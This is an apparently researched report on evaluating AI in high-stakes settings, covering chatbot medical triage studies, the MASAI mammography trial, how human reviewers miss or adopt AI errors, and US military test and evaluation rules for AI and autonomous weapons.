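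More recent models did better on urological emergencies. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in Chinese on 50 vignettes, 25 of which needed emergency care. Each model answered every vignette three times. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised every emergency in every run. Claude Opus 4.8 missed three of the emergencies at least once. Across the nine runs of those three vignettes, it gave the wrong advice five times and the right advice four times, so a patient's safety could depend on which answer the model happened to give.

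A perfect score on 25 emergencies is still compatible with missing up to 11% of similar ones. Cai and colleagues add that a program which always answered "go to the emergency department" would also miss nothing, and would be right half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better, sending only 4% of the non-urgent cases there. But if one real enquiry in 100 were an emergency, about 80% of its emergency referrals would be unnecessary even at that rate. Good triage also doesn't guarantee good advice. Across all six models, 3.1% of answers contained an error that the raters considered dangerous, such as unsafe self-treatment.

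### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

The best-known result comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026), which tested a consumer service that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Testing began two days after the launch. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and one that added test results or examination findings. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. This produced 16 variants of each version and 960 answers in total. For each answer, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

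The AI system under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (52%). All 64 answers came from four vignettes about two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). A supplementary test covered four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Answers | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 16 | 13 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
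| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 16 | 5 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

Adding the textbook emergencies would lower the rate to 17%, and leaving out asthma instead would lower it to 16%. None of these figures estimates the rate among real users, because nobody chose the vignettes to match how often each emergency occurs. An evaluator also learns much less from 16 variants of one vignette than from 16 different emergencies.

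The study is much better evidence of *how* the system fails. In one asthma answer, ChatGPT Health listed rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The system identified emergencies with a familiar name but often missed one when identifying it depended on how the patient's condition was likely to develop.

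Written cases also let researchers change one detail and keep everything else the same. In one case, a 27-year-old patient wrote of having thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis line banner in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 that added normal results. Normal blood tests have no bearing on suicide risk, so this is a clear fault, and hospital records would not have isolated it as clearly. Comments from friends or family changed the advice more often in borderline cases, although nearly all the changed advice stayed within the range physicians had considered acceptable.

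OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design was "a misleading reflection" of ChatGPT's real-world performance, because health conversations in ChatGPT don't usually unfold the way they did in the study.

### How the answer format changes the result

That reply has some support. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same vignettes to six other models and changed the format. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency vignettes, they measured these rates of under-triage:

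| Format | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original wording, with a choice of four letters | 17% |
| A patient's wording, with a choice of four letters | 21% |
| A patient's wording, with an answer in prose | 50% |

The models often wrote something like "get seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high". The four-level scale had no level for same-day care, so two language-model judges scored this as "within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as under-triage. In the prose format, every under-triaged answer was of this kind. An earlier experiment with different asthma vignettes showed the opposite effect. Three models recommended emergency care every time in prose but in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter.

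Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question the answer key. The physician who checked their results didn't agree that the asthma patient needed an emergency department immediately. Ramaswamy's team had three physicians who rated the cases independently, agreed closely and cited clinical guidelines, so one dissenting physician doesn't show that their label for the asthma case was wrong. But 28 of the 33 errors count as errors only if that label is right.

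Real conversations are not necessarily safer. A conditional plan works only if the patient checks the ketones and acts on the result. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did much worse when real people supplied the information. Some left out important details or misread the reply. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore regard their tidy vignettes as a lenient test. The best next experiment is probably the one Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend, in which the model may ask questions and receives answers the researchers wrote in advance.

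*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked the chatbots for a confidence rating with each answer. They under-triaged 23 emergencies and gave a high confidence rating every time, so a clinic that reviewed only answers rated below high confidence would have missed all 23. The chatbots also gave high ratings to 95.6% of all rated answers, so the ratings couldn't separate good advice from bad.

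### Past records

Studies that use hospital records test models on real patients rather than invented ones, in the proportions in which they arrived. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) used records of 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. Twenty-five physicians had rated these patients on arrival with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. Seven language models then rated the same patients from their age, symptoms and any vital signs on record.

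The researchers measured agreement with *weighted kappa*, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scales:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so rating a level 1 patient as level 5 counts 16 times as much as being one level off. DeepSeek v3.1 scored highest, at about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, and GPT-5 Instant scored lowest, at 0.18. The best raw agreement was 61.7%. The models tested are older ones.

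The study is large enough to give a precise estimate, with an interval of 0.457 to 0.476 for DeepSeek. But the researchers excluded about a tenth of DeepSeek's answers as unusable, for example because they named a clinic that didn't exist. Counting those answers as disagreements would lower raw agreement from 61.7% to about 56%. A hospital would also need to know what happens to a patient when the software returns no usable answer.

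A larger problem is that agreement with physicians can't show whether patients were safe. Squaring the disagreement gives the same penalty to a rating two levels too low as to one two levels too high. The ESI also reflects how many tests and treatments a patient will probably need, so some disagreements have little to do with danger. And the physicians' ratings can be wrong. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* cites mis-triage rates of between 14.5% and 33% in emergency departments.

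Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients will need life-saving treatment, and that physicians rated 90 of them as urgent. Three invented models rate the same patients:

| Model | Agreement with physicians | Dangerous cases rated non-urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every physician's rating | 100% | 10 |
| Matches the physicians, except that it misses 50 more dangerous cases | 99.5% | 60 |
| Finds all 100 dangerous cases, but also rates 2,000 harmless ones as urgent | 79.9% | 0 |

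The safest model agrees least with the physicians. It might still be a bad choice, because 2,000 extra urgent patients could delay care for the others, but the agreement score doesn't help with that judgement.

### Counting outcomes instead of agreement

An *outcome-based* definition of under-triage depends on what happened to the patient after the rating. For example, a patient was under-triaged if the system rated them as non-urgent and they needed intensive care or died soon afterwards. Nedos and colleagues didn't follow their patients, so their data can't be used to measure under-triage this way.

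*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes an American study that tested a COVID-19 self-triage tool against an outcome. Patients entered their symptoms, and the researchers checked who visited an emergency department within 48 hours. The tool had recommended emergency care to 14 of the 16 who did, a sensitivity of 87.5% with an interval of 62% to 98%.

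This is closer to what patients care about, but the tool's advice can influence the outcome. People told to go to hospital are more likely to go, and people wrongly told to stay home may stay there and never appear among the 16. Both effects make the tool look better. Intensive care and death depend less on a patient's choice, but good treatment can prevent them, as with sepsis alerts. A patient may also deteriorate in a way nobody could have predicted at triage. Evaluators should therefore report both measures and have physicians review the cases where they conflict.

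Even among studies that compare a tool with a clinician, the definition can decide the result. Alamoudi and colleagues looked for studies of AI triage tools with real primary-care patients and found only four, including the American one. The other three defined under-triage in different ways:

| Country | What counted as under-triage | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | A missed urgent case that could have led to harm | 9 of 581 (2%) |
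| Netherlands | The app advised against calling a doctor when a nurse advised calling | 14 of 126 (11%) |
| Finland | Any rating less urgent than the nurse's | 151 of 877 (17%) |

The Finnish rate is about 11 times the Canadian one, but the Finnish tool isn't necessarily 11 times as dangerous. The Finnish researchers also counted *unsafe* ratings, where the nurse considered a case urgent and the tool didn't. They found 21 among the same 877 patients (2.4%).

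None of the four studies reported serious harm from the tools. This is weak evidence of safety because none of them systematically assessed adverse events. The Finnish researchers examined their 21 unsafe ratings individually and found that no patient's safety had suffered. But the three studies in the table compared the tools' triage with a clinician's judgement for only 1,303 primary-care patients. If the risk of serious harm were one in 1,000, there would be a 27% chance of seeing no cases among that many patients, even with perfect follow-up.

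All four tools also used fixed rules or decision trees. Alamoudi and colleagues found no eligible study of a machine-learning or generative system, so these results may not apply to a chatbot.

### Silent running

Hospitals can test a system on current patients without letting it affect their care. This is called a *silent trial*, or *shadow mode*:

1. The system receives each patient's data as they arrive, with nothing added later.
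2. It stores its rating where the staff can't see it.
3. The staff treat the patient as usual.
4. After a set period, researchers compare the system's ratings and the staff's with what happened to the patients.

A silent trial shows whether the system can handle missing vital signs, misspelt notes and the hospital's real mix of patients. It also compares the system with the staff on the same patients. Staff don't see the system's ratings, so the ratings can't prompt treatment that prevents an outcome.

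Hospitals also use shadow-mode results to configure a system. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes this process in Manchester, where the software can detect 124 findings on a chest X-ray. Before switching it on, the hospital must decide which findings should move a patient up the queue. Staff run the software in shadow mode, model how each choice would affect sensitivity and workload, and obtain local safety approval.

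A study at a children's emergency department in Istanbul came close to a silent trial. Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026), in *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, followed 1,505 children in March and April 2025. A nurse rated each child, and a paediatric specialist did so independently within about half an hour of arrival. Later the same day, researchers entered the child's details into ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3. The specialists had rated 129 children as critical, which here meant ESI level 2:

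| | Critical children recognised, of 129 | Children rated as more urgent than the specialist's rating | Ratings wrong by two or more levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 48 (37%) | 12% | 27 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 107 (83%) | 9% | 11 |
| Grok 3 | 126 (98%) | 36% | 75 |

ChatGPT did better than the nurses on all three measures. Grok missed the fewest critical children, but only 37% of those it classified as critical were critical by the specialist's rating. An emergency department that relied on it would have treated 339 children as critical instead of 129, so the truly critical ones might have waited longer.

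These results are impressive for models that are now old, but they provide little evidence about the most dangerous errors. The study left out children who came by ambulance or with injuries, and none of the remaining 1,505 was at ESI level 1, the most urgent. The specialist's rating was again the reference standard, and the researchers didn't measure how often two specialists would agree. They also excluded unclear answers. Because they entered the data after the examination, the study didn't test whether the chatbots could work at the speed of a real triage desk.

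To show that a system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 critical patients, a silent trial would need to include about 3,000 critical patients and find no misses. At the rate of critical cases in Istanbul, this means following about 35,000 children. A group of hospitals could do this, particularly as the trial doesn't require changes to patients' care. It is harder to decide what to do if the system's hidden rating is critical for a child in the waiting room and the staff disagree. A hospital could let an independent doctor see such cases, but the trial would then no longer be fully silent.

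Silent running also can't show how staff will respond once they see the ratings. They might ignore a correct warning or stop looking for problems the system didn't flag.

### The MASAI trial

A randomised trial includes those responses, because it compares patients whose staff use the system with patients whose staff don't. The largest relevant example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. HealthDay (2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening and excluded 19 from the analysis.

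In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, software in the AI group marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The equivalent of under-triage here is a low score for a woman with cancer, because only one radiologist then reads her mammogram.

Researchers couldn't biopsy every woman with a clear mammogram, so they waited for *interval cancers*, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines as cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Some of these tumours will have grown after the mammogram, so they weren't all misses. But random assignment should make such tumours about equally common in the groups screened with and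 without AI support, so the difference in interval cancer rates should fairly measure the effect of that support.

The ASCO Post gives the final results:

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (95% interval 1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin, and it met that standard. The result is compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise, so the trial would have passed with any margin above 18% but failed with a margin of 10%. An 18% rise would mean 0.28 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about one in 3,600.

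The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Based on the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, or 76 more with AI. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have become apparent within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused any harm. Interval cancers are the better measure of what the system misses.

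Even a trial of this size can miss a rare fault. If the software gave low scores to an unusual type of tumour and five more women had an interval cancer as a result, the AI group's total would rise from about 82 to 87, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The trial supports using AI this way in Swedish screening, but it can't rule out a dangerous fault of this kind.

Emergency triage would be harder to test like this. Suppose one patient in 10,000 dies because of under-triage and an AI system doubles that rate. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the change would need about 235,000 patients in each group. Researchers could count a more common event instead, such as an unplanned transfer to intensive care. If the system doubled the transfer rate from 1% to 2% of patients, about 2,300 in each group would be enough. But researchers would have to assume that a system that doesn't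 increase these transfers doesn't increase deaths from under-triage either.

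## Measuring human review as part of the system

The MASAI trial measured how radiologists and software performed together. Developers more often test the software alone and rely on a person to approve each decision, such as a missile launch, a police referral or the deletion of a database. That person is part of the system, so an evaluator also has to measure how many of the AI's errors the person approves.

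### Errors that get past both

If a reviewer can block any decision, the rate of harmful errors is:

P(AI errs) × P(reviewer misses the error, given that the AI erred)

Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors per million decisions. In a balanced test, where half the AI's decisions are wrong, reviewers catch 95% of the errors. At that rate, they would miss five of the 100 errors. If they catch only 70% in real use, they will miss 30.

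The second term in the formula is the reviewer's error rate on the cases the AI gets wrong, which can differ from the reviewer's overall error rate. A developer who measures the AI and the reviewer separately and multiplies their error rates assumes that the AI's errors are no harder to spot than other cases. Often the same evidence misleads both. Suppose that 1% of a million radar tracks are friendly jets with dead transponders. The AI misjudges one in 100 of these jets and no other tracks, so it makes 100 errors. A reviewer working alone misjudges 60% of these jets but only 4.4% of other tracks, or about 5% overall. Multiplying the two overall rates predicts five errors per million tracks. The true figure is about 60, because all the AI's errors fall on tracks that also confuse the reviewer.

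The AI's predictions can also change the reviewer's judgment. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rated their concern about patients in ten past intensive-care cases. Tested separately, the people and the algorithm seemed to complement each other, since the algorithm struggled with some cases that the nurses found easy. But when participants saw misleading predictions on those easy cases, they misjudged the cases too. The most accurate predictions made participants 53 to 67% better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases, while the most misleading ones made them 96 to 120% worse. A fall of more than 100% suggests that they worried more about patients who were not in danger than about those who were.

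The account comes from the researchers who developed this kind of test, and ten cases is a small sample. It is still good evidence against multiplying separate error rates, because neither separate test would have revealed the problem.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, people missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

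Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among radiologists at work in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, they missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital.

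Evans and colleagues couldn't make the two settings identical, so rarity may not explain the whole difference in misses. Part of the difference probably arose because the radiologists wanted more evidence before reporting a cancer, since false positives also fell, from 27% to 20%. But under the usual bell-curve model of detection, a stricter threshold that reduced false positives by that much would raise misses only from 12% to about 17%. The sample was also small, and 15 misses in 50 are compatible with a true rate of 18% to 45%.

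The broader evidence does point to a change of threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other objects. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. The average effect may be too large, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts and because many laboratories tell participants after each image whether they were right, which strengthens the effect. Few real reviewers get such feedback.

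Most of these studies used targets that appeared in 2 to 5% of images, far more often than one AI error in 10,000 decisions. Mitroff and Biggs studied rarer targets with a baggage-screening game. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who caught 27% of the AI's errors in the first example would miss 73 errors per million decisions. Approving a software command differs considerably from searching a picture, so these figures are a reason to measure reviewers in real use rather than an estimate of what they will miss.

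### Automation bias

People may also show *automation bias*, relying too heavily on automated advice and discounting evidence against it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine radiologists and 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery.

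Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain in 63% of their ratings that these harmless structures were not aneurysms. When the software falsely marked the structures, this fell to 23%. The three most experienced readers stayed at 63%. The software also raised the whole group's sensitivity from 88% to 97% with no change in specificity, so a hospital could reasonably want it, particularly if experienced radiologists check its findings. But the experiment concerned false alarms, and many of the readers said they weren't very worried about aneurysms that the software might miss.

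Training people to question AI doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

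Review worked better in a trial of AI for lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted an AI error to the patient's detriment in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the pathologists went from right to wrong in 10% of the cases where it erred. The 10% is closer to what an evaluator needs to predict the effect of a better or worse AI, because the 0.2% depends on how often the current AI errs. The 10% is a lower limit on the share of AI errors that got through, since it leaves out cases the pathologists would have got wrong without the AI.

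When reviewers follow bad AI advice, time pressure can make their errors larger. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. The experts abandoned correct estimates after bad advice at a rate of about 7%. They didn't do this more often under a time limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

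### What the Patriot crews could supervise

In all these experiments, the AI was wrong fairly often, but military crews may watch a system for months without seeing it fail. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains why people supervise such systems badly. Hawley, a psychologist, draws on more than 35 years' work with the Patriot, and led the Army's efforts to improve crews' vigilance after the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003.

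People can't stay alert for long when nothing happens. A general described the crews' job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People also learn to stop checking after a long run of correct decisions. When something goes wrong, they first have to work out what is going on, because the system has been doing the work.

Supervising the Patriot also takes more skill than operating a simpler system, because the crew must understand how the software reaches its decisions. But after the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut crews' training and assigned less experienced people to them. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

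The second shootdown shows that a person can complete an approval step without meaning to approve the action that follows. After the loss of the British Tornado, commanders put the Patriot launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire until a person had made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and shot down a US Navy F/A-18. A log would show a human order before the launch, although the officer had intended only to prepare the launchers.

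Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so his explanation isn't just hindsight. He gives no miss rate, and he says specialists can predict what kinds of errors crews will make much better than how many they will make or when. Crews later learned to question the Patriot's identifications, but he reports that similar mistakes still happened in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

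### Seeding real work with known errors

A reviewer's record from routine work is a poor measure of their vigilance. If the AI errs on average once in 10,000 decisions, a reviewer who catches 70% of its errors still has about a 50% chance of reviewing 10,000 decisions without catching any. Their record would then look much like that of someone who approves everything.

Evaluators can instead insert known errors into the reviewers' work, which takes far less testing than measuring the whole system directly. Showing directly that the AI and reviewer together let through fewer than one error per 100,000 decisions would take about 300,000 reviewed decisions without a harmful error. But if the AI alone makes no errors in 30,000 trials, its error rate is below one in 10,000 at 95% confidence. If the reviewers then catch all of 29 inserted errors, their miss rate is below 10%, also at 95% confidence.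 Together, the two results support the same limit with at least 90% confidence, provided that the inserted errors are as hard to catch as the AI's real ones.

Airports use *threat image projection* to test baggage screeners. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener spots it, and then displays a message that it was a test. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport.

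That figure may be too high, because some of the images look fake. When 51 screeners rated a sample, 34% of the images showed an unrealistic scene or a visible fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. If screeners caught all of these, their hit rate on the realistic images would be about 82%. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the method useful, since most images looked real. The problem was much less common for images projected onto bags than onto loose items in trays.

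A platform could use the same method to test its content moderators. It would insert posts for which the right decision is known but the AI's recommendation is wrong, keep the reviewer's decision from affecting any account, and record whether the reviewer corrected the AI. Evans and colleagues' experiment is a good model. They used real mammograms with invented names and kept the results out of the official records, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. The platform should likewise use errors its AI has made, since invented ones may be easier to spot. A navy would have to run such tests in exercises, because a fake missile on a live display could cause a real accident.

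Seeding also makes errors more common, which weakens the prevalence effect the evaluator wants to measure. Evans and colleagues raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%. If the AI errs once in 10,000 decisions and the platform adds one error per 1,000, reviewers will meet errors 11 times as often as before. Adding only one per 10,000 would double the rate, but collecting results on 50 seeded errors would then take 500,000 decisions. A team of 20 people each reviewing 500 posts a day would need 50 working days.

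Permanently seeding review with known errors may help reviewers catch more real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a rare letter among similar ones. Adding trials with known targets helped the students find more of the real targets, but mostly those that resembled the added ones. Reviewers who train on the AI's old errors could therefore score well and still miss a new kind. The benefit may also be small compared with other safeguards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

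### Joint testing with good and bad advice

Seeding shows how reviewers perform when errors are rare, but it produces few results and doesn't explain them. In a *joint test*, evaluators give people the same kinds of case with correct, incorrect or no advice, and report the results for each condition separately. The nursing experiment did this with AI predictions of varying quality.

Reporting the effects of correct and incorrect AI feedback separately matters because an average can hide the harm. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people who read X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after seeing correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after seeing incorrect feedback. For students, the loss was 9.6 points. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the average effect on the whole group would be a gain of 11.6 points, even though accuracy would fall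 in the other 10% of cases.

The test should include cases that reviewers find easy without AI, because bad advice can do unexpected harm there. It should also give participants time to develop the trust they would have in real use. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions about mammograms. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Very experienced readers gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the rates were 79.7% and 19.8%. The AI was simulated and wrong far more often than a hospital would accept, so these rates don't apply directly to practice. But radiologists who had seen months of good suggestions would also have much more reason to trust the AI than these participants had after ten.

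### When human review helps

The best argument for human review is that a person may have information the AI lacks. A moderator can ask a colleague about local slang, and a nurse can look at the patient. This is a good reason to expect the reviewer to catch errors the AI can't, unless the reviewer sees only the AI's summary or the same radar track the AI used. An evaluator can test whether the extra information helps by taking cases where the AI was wrong and comparing which errors are caught by reviewers who have the information and by reviewers who don't.

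A reviewer also needs the authority and time to delay. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that many misses of rare targets are hasty responses, which people can correct if they get the chance. Giving reviewers a short period to cancel an approval could therefore help. Forcing them to wait before responding is less promising, since Becker and colleagues note that this failed to eliminate the prevalence effect in earlier research.

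Reviewers also sometimes block correct decisions, and the resulting delays can do harm. Suppose that a reviewer catches 70 of the AI's 100 errors in a million decisions but also blocks 1% of the correct ones. That is about 10,000 needless blocks, or 143 for each error caught. These blocks do little harm if each one means that someone confirms a deletion an hour later, but they may do far too much during a heavy missile attack, for which even Hawley accepts a high level of automation.

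Supporters of human review also value accountability, since a person can be asked to explain a decision and answer for it. Accountability may make reviewers more careful, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with it. But it can also push reviewers towards agreeing with the AI. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding they doubted, because ignoring it could have legal consequences. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

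## Military test and evaluation, and the errors it missed

Other officials had tested the Patriot system and approved it for use long before the crews operated it. The American armed forces call this process *test and evaluation*. Their current rules for AI cover much of what earlier sections recommend, including realistic conditions, data that developers have never seen, and trials with real crews. But the rules don't cover some of the software that now helps to choose targets.

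### From development to the field

A new American weapon normally goes through four stages:

1. In *developmental testing*, engineers check whether the system and its parts meet their specifications. An AI model may be tested alone, on stored data.
2. In *operational testing*, military crews use the complete system in conditions meant to resemble combat. Separate test agencies run these trials. For major programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the plans.
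3. In *weapons review*, lawyers check that the weapon is consistent with the law of war. Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before use.
4. After *fielding*, when the weapon enters operational use, the armed forces are supposed to keep collecting data and test any changes.

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), from the Department of Defense, governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. It requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt. The aim is to reduce *unintended engagements*, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target, to "acceptable levels". The directive adds that "acceptable" doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, achieved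 by never attacking anything.

The directive gives no acceptable error rate, but it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre (2023) noted that the 2023 revision also replaced a requirement that testing "ensure" weapons work properly with one that it "provide sufficient confidence" that they do, which he called softer. The new wording is more accurate, since no finite number of tests can guarantee that a weapon will work properly, but it leaves room for disagreement about what is sufficient. For example, sixty live trials without an error show, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 5%, and two officials could disagree about whether that is enough.

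For systems that use AI, operational testers also follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which separates four sets of data:

- Training data, from which the model learns.
- Validation data, which developers use to tune it.
- Test data, which developers and testers share.
- Independent test data, which developers never see. These include unfamiliar conditions and allow for wrong inputs.

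The manual requires test plans to include accuracy, precision (also called positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). Testers must also assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, so the manual treats users as part of the system. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds methods for the developmental stage, such as adversarial testing and *runtime assurance*, in which a separate mechanism keeps the system within safe limits during use.

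### Systems outside the rules

The directive applies only to weapons, which appears to exclude Project Maven's main product, the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes software that detects objects in images, manages lists of targets and lets a user order a strike. A person still makes the decision, so the software counts as decision support.

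Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI controlling it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues instead that the kill chain should itself count as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. The second view has an advantage for an evaluator, because a wrong recommendation that a busy officer approves can kill the same people as a wrong decision by an autonomous weapon.

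The manual, the military's main one for operational tests of AI, is broader than the directive and covers AI-enabled systems whether or not they are weapons. But it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Anthropic's Claude, a generative model, was part of Maven during the war with Iran in 2026 and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither the directive nor the manual seems to have covered that use, though the military may have tested it under other rules and kept the results secret.

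The directive exempts all purely semi-autonomous weapons from approval by the three senior officials. It also exempts autonomous systems that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles, and that an operator can stop them. This second exemption is understandable because these systems may have only seconds to act, but the Patriot was doing much the same job in 2003. All exempt weapons must still be tested. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for other weapons too.

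Just Security points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, and that only military doctrine and policy limit them to semi-autonomous use. A commander can change a policy much faster than an engineer can redesign a weapon, so testers should examine every mode the weapon can enter, including those crews are ordered not to use.

### Staff cuts and an overdue rewrite

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, describing some of its functions as redundant. Nobody has shown that the cuts caused a particular error, but unless the office was doing unnecessary work, the remaining 46 people have to review fewer test plans or spend less time on each.

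On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would protect American and allied personnel if the new version "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon didn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the best public guide. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported a separate attempt by Congress to set rules, which need more than a panel's approval to become law.

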